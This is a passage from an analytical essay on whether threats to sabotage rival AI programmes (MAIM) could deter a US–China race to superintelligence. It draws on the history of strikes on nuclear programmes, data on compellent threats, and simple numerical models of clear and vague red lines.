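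The connection could also run the other way. A larger apparent advantage from superintelligence would frighten China more and make the United States more reluctant to give it up. If China was more likely to attack when the United States was determined, the same figures in reverse would lower the estimate to about 20%. The assumption of independence is therefore not a serious flaw, because the three percentages are uncertain by more than the error it introduces.

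A bigger problem is that Delaney misdescribes the 25%. He calls it the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already requires a delay of six months, so on his own figures the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that this delay happens and the United States also backs down. Delaney recognises that China's threat might convince the United States not to race at all, which is the outcome supporters of deterrence most want. But his multiplication leaves this outcome out, because there would be no attack and the second premise would count as false.

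### What leaders in Washington and Beijing seem to believe

Both of the earlier calculations depend on how much advantage superintelligence would bring, and Fearon thinks people exaggerate it. In his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, he argues that to overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work at the first attempt, with no realistic way to test them together. The enemy could add decoys, hide more weapons, or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion even though it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population.

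If Fearon is right, both sides have less at stake. If the loss and the prize in the illustrations were cut from 100 to 30, an attack would never be worthwhile, and the punishment needed to stop the racer would fall from 100 to about 18. The threat would be hard to believe, but the government would also have much less reason to make it.

But governments will act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. According to the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect the first state with advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly and keep it for a long time.

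There are few signs that Chinese leaders expect this. Mazarr, writing early in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises reports on official Chinese thinking. Most agree that Chinese experts do not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Jacob Stokes of CNAS reached a similar conclusion, and Delaney adds that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. All of this evidence is second-hand, and the leaders' private views could differ.

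Chinese leaders worry openly about accidents. In June 2026 President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, and a month later he called on countries to keep it under human control. But his government has rejected calls to slow AI development. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

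American leaders talk about AI more openly as a contest. In September President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and dismissed warnings about the technology as a "sick conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. These statements show a strong desire to win, but not that either man expects the winner to be able to disarm the loser. Mazarr's impression was that American officials and AI leaders simply assume they are ahead and can stay there.

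There is also little evidence that Washington has worked out when it would act. The South China Morning Post, quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, reports that Stokes urged the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to begin assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures against Chinese AI. This suggests he did not think they had finished that work.

On this evidence, neither government appears frightened enough to make MAIM's most severe threats believable today, though that could change quickly if one of them saw signs of a recursion. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should make China more aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence. But greater belief in superintelligence would make the threatening state more willing to attack and the developing state harder to deter. If both states came to value superintelligence twice as highly, the threatening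 state would attack at a 20% chance of disaster instead of 40%, and the developing state would stop only for a punishment greater than 217 instead of 100. Import AI describes a related dilemma for people who brief policymakers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could prepare leaders for it or persuade them to start a war.

### When companies build the AI

The discussion so far has treated the United States and China each as a single decision-maker. Delaney considers this somewhat accurate for China, but in the United States private companies make many of the key decisions. He thinks the American government would probably take a more active role if China began attacking AI projects.

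Until then, the company and the country would have different things to lose. If the company received the whole prize but bore only a tenth of the punishment, the punishment in the illustration would have to exceed 1,000, rather than 100, to make it stop. A threat of trade sanctions or wider hostilities might therefore frighten the government much more than the company. A threat to the company's data centres would probably worry the company more, because its owners would bear most of the loss. Investors might also withdraw before any government had decided what to do.

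The companies could also be more willing to slow down than the government. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace while Trump was dismissing the danger. Even their call did little to reassure Beijing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticising "narratives of threat", CBS News reports.

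Chinese officials might also misjudge how closely the companies and the government work together. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The suspicion has some basis, since the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory. They would then have less reason to fear American domination, but more reason to fear an accident.

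Private ownership also makes promises less reliable. A company's pledge to use its AI peacefully would not bind a government that later bought the system or took control of it. A president could not reliably keep a pledge to stop a recursion without the legal power to close a laboratory and a way to find out what its researchers were doing.

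## What happened when states threatened rivals' weapons programmes?

No government is known to have carried out a threat against a rival's AI programme, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. These also took years, had civilian uses, and frightened other states long before they produced a weapon.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey written before the recent strikes on Iran, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. Few followed a clear demand to stop or face attack, so they are better evidence about strikes than about the kind of threat MAIM depends on.

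### The Soviet Union and China

From 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to preserve that monopoly by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the ability to make atomic weapons in any country it did not fully trust. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

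President Truman never made that threat. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, it was sending its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The CIA also thought there was more time. It considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was increasingly able to retaliate.

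American power alone did not deter Stalin from building atomic bombs. He knew that the United States could attack the Soviet Union with its own, and this may have made him hurry.

The United States came closer to attacking China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. His officials considered options including airstrikes, Taiwanese saboteurs and, according to Fuhrmann, tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

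A State Department study argued that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify attacking China's weapons programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked strike. China tested one the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised that it used enriched uranium. Because they had misunderstood the programme, a strike might have hit the wrong plants.

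The disaster feared from a nuclear-armed China did not happen, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. China agreed to talks about the border but kept its weapons.

### Raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft, without a final warning to Iraq, destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful research. Iranian jets had attacked the reactor the previous year and done little damage. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, should have made it difficult to use for weapons, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs".

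People still disagree about whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, claimed that the Iraqi programme was "never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls his claim misleading at best, citing research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and others.

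The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi sources that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs and that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid. The attack led Saddam to start one in secret. When the Gulf War interrupted it ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

The raid had some of the effect its supporters claim. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, and enriching uranium was slower and more difficult than the route Israel had closed. But Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years if it had not provoked an unrelated war by invading Kuwait.

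The war did not eliminate Iraq's programme. Fuhrmann notes that many American bombs missed and that planners did not know about some facilities. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in January 1993.

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush was confident that the US Air Force could do so, but thought that an attack without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel carried out the strike itself that September. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

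Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its reactor, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt it. Israel stayed silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to pretend that nothing important had happened. The raid was brute force in Schelling's sense, because Israel had not given Syria a chance to comply.

### North Korea in 1994

The North Korean crisis is closer to what supporters of AI deterrence have in mind, because it combined a believable threat with an offer. In the early 1990s the IAEA found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea said it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence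 secretary, later said he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped restart negotiations. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less useful for making weapons.

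North Korea's freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The United States did not attack, although the plutonium plant it had been ready to bomb in 1994 was running again. North Korean artillery could still have killed many people in and around Seoul.

It is hard to say how much the threat contributed to the agreement, because North Korea also faced possible UN sanctions and received something for complying. The Agreed Framework fits the earlier illustration of a developing state's choice, in which a reward greatly reduced the punishment needed to make the state stop. It also shows that a threatening state must be willing to repeat the threat years later.

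### Iraq in 2003

In 2002 the United States threatened Iraq with war over weapons programmes it believed Saddam had revived. Iraq let inspectors return that November. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a renewed nuclear programme. Bush then gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, and invaded when they did not. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

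Iraq had no programme to give up, and it had trouble proving this. It may also have had little reason to expect that compliance would prevent an invasion. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, mentions that some scholars think the Bush administration planned to invade whatever Iraq did.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro use this war to illustrate a mathematical model in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that a country will not try to arm if its rival can clearly see whether it is arming, because it knows the rival would attack. When arming is hard to detect, the country may be tempted to do it in secret, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without proof.

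A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the bomb is worth 100 to the developing state, the programme costs 10, and an attack would succeed and cost the state a further 200. The threatening state has a chance *d* of finding proof in time. If it attacks only when it has proof, a secret programme is worth

(1 − *d*) × 100 − *d* × 200 − 10

to the developing state. This is positive only if *d* is below 30%. The intelligence therefore does not have to be very good for the threat to work, because the attack would be so costly.

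If the intelligence is worse than that, the threatening state can no longer rely on waiting for proof, so it will weigh the expected harms as before and may attack on suspicion. If a war would harm it a fifth as much as a hostile bomb would, a more than 20% chance that its rival is arming would be enough for it to attack. The developing state has a reason to arm just often enough to keep suspicion near 20%, since arming more often would guarantee an attack. At that level, four out of five attacks made without proof would hit a state that was not arming.

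Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result is that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't building the bomb. If the war cost half as much as the bomb, half of the attacks would be mistaken. A government that thinks it can win quickly and cheaply, as many American officials did in 2003, will not insist on good evidence.

### Iran before the war of 2026

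Iran's nuclear programme has been through nearly every stage of the escalation ladder that MAIM describes for AI programmes. Foreign agencies spied on it, Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, and assassins killed several of its scientists, but Iran did not abandon it.

An agreement restricted Iran's programme for longer. In 2015 Iran accepted inspections and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, in exchange for relief from sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms usable in a bomb. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran gradually broke the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. A bomb normally needs about 90%, but reaching 60% takes most of the work.

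In the spring of 2025 Trump demanded a new agreement and gave Iran sixty days. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the deadline. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. This time the threat was clear, came with a deadline, and was carried out during negotiations.

Officials disagreed about how much damage the strikes had done. Trump insisted they had "obliterated" the programme. The US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at "maybe a few months" in a classified report described in the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The Pentagon soon raised the estimate to between one and two years, "probably closer to two", though Middle East Eye notes that the Pentagon's spokesman gave no evidence. According to Iran International, the French intelligence chief, Nicolas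 Lerner, thought the strikes had seriously affected every stage of the programme but destroyed only a small part of the highly enriched uranium.

Lerner's distinction helps explain why the estimates differed. Bombs can destroy an enrichment plant, but a country that has kept its enriched uranium may need only a small secret plant to enrich it to weapons grade. An analyst who looked mainly at the ruined buildings would expect a longer delay than one who was worried about the uranium.

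On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for inspections, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

Iran may not have rushed to build a bomb. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (Piotrowski, 2026) cites an American intelligence judgement that Iran had decided not to resume work on a weapon. It had been content to keep the option open, with enough uranium enriched to 60% for eight or nine bombs, but that policy did not protect it from a second attack.

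### Iran since February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, partly on the grounds that it was developing a bomb, and hit nuclear sites again. In April, Arab News' *Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out* (2026) quoted an Israeli diplomatic source as saying that Iran was "no longer a threshold power as it once was". The same month, The New Arab's *Iran 'retains nuclear capabilities' despite weeks of bombardment* (2026) reported a Wall Street Journal finding that Iran still had the main things it would need to make a weapon.

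In June, American officials read journalists a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But American forces were striking Iran in July, when US intelligence analysts judged that the attacks were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) describes assessments that, by September, the Iranian government believed it better understood the limits of American pressure.

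The strikes do seem to have stopped much of the programme for now. In late October the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026 (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026)). But his inspectors had not been able to enter the sites, and satellite images cannot show activity inside tunnels.

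Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the 2025 strikes. The larger uncertainty is what has happened to it since, which the IAEA has not been able to verify. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. Grossi has said that the uranium is widely thought to have stayed near Isfahan.

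Iran may have another enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years, said in November that the damage might achieve only "a delay of another two or three years". In the interview, published in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, he said that Iran still had the staff, the knowledge and most of the equipment to rebuild. His figure is one expert's judgement, which nobody can check without inspections.

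The threats now make inspections harder to arrange. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss restarting inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to attack Iran's nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran may be using this as an excuse, but it has reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help an enemy choose targets, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control generally.

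Iran also says it put some of its nuclear sites underground because of American and Israeli threats. Mohammad Eslami, who runs the programme, repeated this on 29 November, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has an interest in blaming Iran's enemies, but the explanation is plausible, since Iran had seen Israel bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor.

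Iran had still not yielded at the start of December. In November it had refused to send its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026)). Trump had suggested that Iran had until the new year to accept a deal. On 4 December he said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz closed to ships it had not approved and said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable.

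The campaign had some success in denying Iran a weapon, because Iran had no known bomb and had apparently lost most of its capacity to enrich uranium. But threats, two rounds of bombing and a blockade had so far failed to compel Iran to hand over its uranium or let inspectors in. The war had also given Iranian leaders a stronger reason to want a nuclear deterrent.

### How often do military threats work?

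These cases are too few and too different to give a success rate. Sechser assembled 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. He included demands on any subject, from disputed land to weapons inspections. The target fully complied in 87 episodes, or 41%. This is a little higher than Downes's 35% for compellence, which came from several datasets with different definitions.

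| Threats in Sechser's data | Share that won full compliance |
|---|---|
| All threats | 41% (87 of 210) |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 18% (6 of 33) |
| All other combinations | 46% (81 of 177) |
| The threatening state spent more on its armed forces | 36% (59 of 163) |
| The threatening state spent less, or no more | 60% (28 of 47) |
| The threatening state made a show of force | 50% (81 of 162) |
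| No show of force | 12.5% (6 of 48) |

Surprisingly, stronger states did worse. Sechser suggests that their targets have an extra reason to resist, because a powerful state may come back with more demands if they give in. This is the problem of assurance again. Another possibility is that powerful states usually get their way without an explicit threat, and make one only when the other side is unusually stubborn.

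The figures are simple comparisons that do not adjust for other differences between the cases, so they should not be read as the odds that a particular threat will work. Sechser also left out vague demands because he wanted cases in which both sides understood what was at stake. His data therefore cannot show whether ambiguity helps.

Threats accompanied by a show of force, such as moving troops, succeeded four times as often as threats without one. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because a state that relies on secret cyberweapons would have little force to display.

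Sechser's dataset also contains few confrontations like one between Washington and Beijing. Only 8% of its pairs of states involved one major power threatening another. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked specifically at nuclear compellence and found that it succeeded 30% of the time. They expect a state to do better if it could inflict much more nuclear damage than its opponent. China and the United States would both suffer terribly in a nuclear war, so neither could count on that advantage.

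### When do states attack nuclear programmes, and does it delay them?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tests statistically which circumstances made this more likely. Attacks and plans for attacks were more common when the two states had fought before, when the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged.

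The study did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Several cases that Fuhrmann describes seem to contradict this. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but decided against it, partly because it expected other countries to condemn the attack. The discrepancy may arise because the study counts plans as well as attacks. A frightened government may draw up a plan whatever the consequences, then reconsider them before it orders an attack.

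In a second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Fuhrmann and Kreps asked whether strikes delay nuclear programmes. They summarised both studies in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2012), concluding that some strikes had helped to delay programmes, especially when the target kept its important facilities in one place and the attacker knew where they were. An attack could also frighten away foreign suppliers, as the Osirak raid did in France.

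They expected a strike on Iran to be less effective because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild. The events of 2025 and 2026 have mostly supported this expectation, although the damage was considerable. They also thought an attack was less likely than news reports suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries fired at each other's territory in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme the next year.

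Past strikes look more effective than they should because governments choose when to attack. Israel bombed a Syrian programme that it could stop by destroying one building. A government that considered a strike hopeless would have left the programme alone, and that decision would not count as a failed strike. The success rate of past strikes is therefore a poor guide to the odds against a harder target.

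### Programmes that never began

The record of threats is distorted in the other direction, because a threat that persuades a government never to start a nuclear programme leaves no crisis for researchers to count. Lebow and Stein (1990) made a related criticism of two well-known studies of deterrence, pointing out that it is hard to infer whether a supposed challenger ever intended to act.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 governments want nuclear weapons. Fear of the consequences stops 60 of them from starting a programme. The other 40 start one, and four of those later give in. A researcher who looks only at actual programmes will find that threats worked in four of 40 cases, or 10%. If the governments that never started are included, threats worked in 64 of 100 cases.

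In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that punished countries for trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deterred most countries that depended on American trade or protection, because they had a lot to lose. The countries that went ahead depended on the United States much less, so sanctions had little effect on them. Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, together with a new dataset of American sanctions, and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

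Comparing dependent countries with independent ones is a sensible way to look for the effect of threats that never led to a crisis. But the result has another possible explanation, because a country that depends on American protection also has less need for its own bomb. Miller also studied sanctions rather than bombing. His argument gives some hope of deterring AI programmes early, but it supports a standing economic penalty against dependent states more than a threat to bomb a great power.

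The political scientist Matthew Kroenig made a similar claim about force in 2025, writing that other leaders must now expect that an illegal weapons programme could bring "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disagrees with him. Either might be right, and it will take years to find out. If no new country starts a nuclear programme, that will support Kroenig's claim but not prove it. A government that instead concludes that it needs a bomb before anyone attacks will try to keep its programme secret.

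### How far the comparison applies to AI

Nearly all the states that were attacked were much weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. In the few exceptions, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969 but didn't. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so the successful raids on Iraq and Syria are very weak evidence of whether either would bomb the other's data centres. The American decision not to attack China in 1964, even though China did not yet have a bomb, is probably more relevant.

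Nuclear material is also easier to track than progress in AI. A bomb needs a certain quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and producing it takes large industrial plants. Even so, the IAEA has lost track of 440 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium. An AI laboratory doesn't have to accumulate any comparable substance before it can start a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A developer can also copy a trained model to another site before an attack, which Iran can't do with its uranium.

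Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that this matters most for mild threats. In the illustration above, spies had to detect only 30% of secret programmes because the threatened attack would be so damaging. If the threat were only to ruin the project, spies would have to detect nearly all such programmes, as in the earlier illustration of pure denial.

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses, but AI has more of them. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. But a country can have nuclear power without enriching its own uranium, and most countries have forgone nuclear weapons without giving up much else. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI as a "general purpose technology", one with uses throughout the economy. A country that agreed to stop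 building the most capable models would therefore give up more than one that promised not to build nuclear weapons, and fewer governments would accept such a demand voluntarily.

Some of the nuclear experience probably applies to AI. Iraq and Iran both moved work to places that were harder to find or to bomb, and the UAE is now planning something similar for its data centres. The scientists usually survived and kept their knowledge. The longest pauses under pressure, in North Korea after 1994 and in Iran after 2015, came from agreements that gave the country something in return. Both programmes resumed when the agreements failed.

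The nuclear cases also suggest that attackers do best when they target a bottleneck. During the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, because they thought the programme depended on it. One bombing raid delayed production by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water to Germany. The closest equivalent for AI is Taiwan's advanced chip factories. Destroying them would set back a rival's AI programme for longer than destroying a data centre, but the attacker would also lose its own supply of chips.

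## Can an unclear red line deter better than a clear one?

In a nuclear dispute, a government can set its red line at a number, as the 2015 agreement with Iran did for uranium enrichment. AI research has no such number, so a state making a threat may have to leave its red line unclear. Some strategists think an unclear line is preferable anyway, because a rival that doesn't know how far it can safely go may stop sooner.

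Most of the argument concerns vagueness about the trigger, which has different effects from vagueness about the response.

### Reasons to keep a rival guessing

A rival that faces a clear red line knows how much it can do without being punished. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, uses "green lights" for the activities that the United States and its allies would let a suspect nuclear programme continue. If a government forbade AI training runs above a certain size, its rival could train models just below the limit and put its effort into better algorithms. If the line is vague, the rival does not know how far it can safely go, so a cautious rival has to leave a margin.

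One vague warning can also cover several dangers. MIRI notes that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as "critical capabilities" alongside fully autonomous AI research, so MAIM has more than one possible red line. A government that wanted precise red lines would need one for each capability. *Guidelines for laying down red lines*, an opinion article in The Hill, warns that a government weakens its credibility by declaring too many.

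Vagueness also protects the threatening state from its own mistakes. If it announces a precise line and the rival crosses it harmlessly, it must either attack over something unimportant or back down in public. This is a serious risk with AI, because a threshold that looks alarming today may describe an ordinary commercial product in two years.

A vague warning may also provoke the rival less, because a government that stops at a line its enemy has publicly drawn appears to be taking orders.

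These advantages depend on the rival believing that some line exists. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from the American advocacy organisation JINSA, recommended that Washington give Iran "a firm but not overly precise red line", but only if Washington also had a clear record of military action against Iranian provocations. The firmness would have to come from that record, since the wording would be vague.

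### Reasons to be clear

A rival may take a vague red line for a bluff, because governments that don't intend to act also make vague threats. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a related problem, in which a defender gives something up to signal how much it values what it is protecting. Some signalling plans that would serve the defender well fail unless it can commit to following them, because a defender with little at stake gains by copying one with a lot at stake. The model concerns resolve rather than the position of a line. But if governments will copy signals that require a sacrifice, they will also copy vague statements, which require almost none.

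A rival that takes the threat seriously may still want to find out where the line is, and the obvious way is to advance a little and see what happens.

A rival may also cross an unclear line without knowing it. RUSI's *Iran*, a briefing paper from a British defence think tank, warned that Iran might cross unclear American and Israeli lines by accident and trigger military action. The resulting war would be especially wasteful if Iran would have stopped had it known where the lines were. Benson recognises in *Constructing International Security* that the idea of ambiguity keeping the peace is counterintuitive, because people have blamed vague commitments for many wars. The most famous example is Britain's commitment before the First World War.

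### An illustration of clear and unclear lines

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when each kind of line works better. A rival chooses how far to take its AI programme, from *x* = 0 (no progress) to *x* = 1 (everything it wants). The rival gains 100*x*, and loses *C* if *x* goes past the threatening state's line.

Suppose first that the line is clearly at 0.6. The rival gets 60 by stopping there. If it crosses, it loses *C* however far it goes, so it does best by going all the way and getting 100 − *C*. It therefore stops at 0.6 if *C* is at least 40.

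Now suppose the rival thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Each step of 0.01 within that range gains it 1 and adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of losing *C*. If *C* is more than 40, no step is worth taking on its own. The rival's choice is between stopping at 0.4, which is safe and gives it 40, and going all the way, which gives it 100 − *C*. It stops if *C* is at least 60, and otherwise goes all the way.

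| Loss from a response (*C*) | Clear line at 0.6 | Line somewhere from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Goes all the way | Goes all the way |
| 50 | Stops at 0.6 | Goes all the way |
| 70 | Stops at 0.6 | Stops at 0.4 |

An unclear red line produces more restraint than a clear one when the threat is severe, but none when the threat is moderate. This is because a rival has to give up more to avoid an unclear line, in this case 60 instead of 40, and it will do so only to avoid a larger loss.

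A clear line at 0.4 would have the same effect as the unclear one, because the rival would stop there if *C* was at least 60. So uncertainty itself doesn't deter the rival any better in this model, and an unclear line is preferable only if the state can threaten it more credibly. The rival may not believe a government that promises to attack at 0.4 but would really attack only at 0.6. With an unclear line, the government only has to persuade the rival that an attack *might* come that early. A rival at 0.5 would put the chance at 25%.

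The more uncertain the rival is, the more severe the threat has to be:

| Where the rival thinks the line is | Where it stops | Loss needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | 100 |

In the last case, the threatening state would have to inflict a loss as large as the whole prize, because a rival with no idea where the line is can stop safely only at the very beginning.

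In the model so far, a response is certain once the rival crosses the line. If vagueness makes the rival only 80% sure of a response, a loss of 70 becomes an expected loss of 56, which is less than 60, so deterrence fails and the rival goes all the way. A clear line at 0.6 would still hold, because 56 is more than 40. With *C* at 70, the clear line works as long as the rival thinks a response is at least 57% likely, while the unclear one requires about 86%. A government can therefore be vague about its response if its trigger is clear, but being vague about both is much riskier.

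The rival may also guess wrong. Suppose it believes the line is somewhere from 0.6 to 1.0, but the true line is 0.5. With *C* at 70, the rival stops at 0.6, thinking that is safe, and the threatening state attacks. The rival ends up with 60 − 70 = −10. If it had known the true line, it would have stopped at 0.5 and kept 50. The threat was severe enough to deter the rival, and failed only because the rival did not know where the line was.

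Even a rival that guesses correctly needs to believe that stopping is safe. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a deliberately simple model of an alliance facing an adversary, bases its analysis on the probabilities of "true" and "false" retaliation. In the illustration, suppose the rival expects a response 80% of the time when it goes all the way (true retaliation), but also 30% of the time when it stops at 0.6 (false retaliation). Stopping is then worth 60 − 21 = 39 and going on is worth 100 − 56 = 44, so the rival goes on. Without the false retaliation, stopping would have been worth 60 and the rival would have stopped.

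The result for *C* = 70 also depends on each bit of progress being worth the same. With AI, the last part may be worth the most, because that is where a recursion might produce superintelligence. If the rival gained 100*x*² instead, stopping at 0.6 would be worth 36 and stopping at 0.4 only 16, while going all the way would still be worth 30. The rival would then stop at the clear line but go all the way if the line were unclear, so the clear line would deter better.

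### Salami tactics

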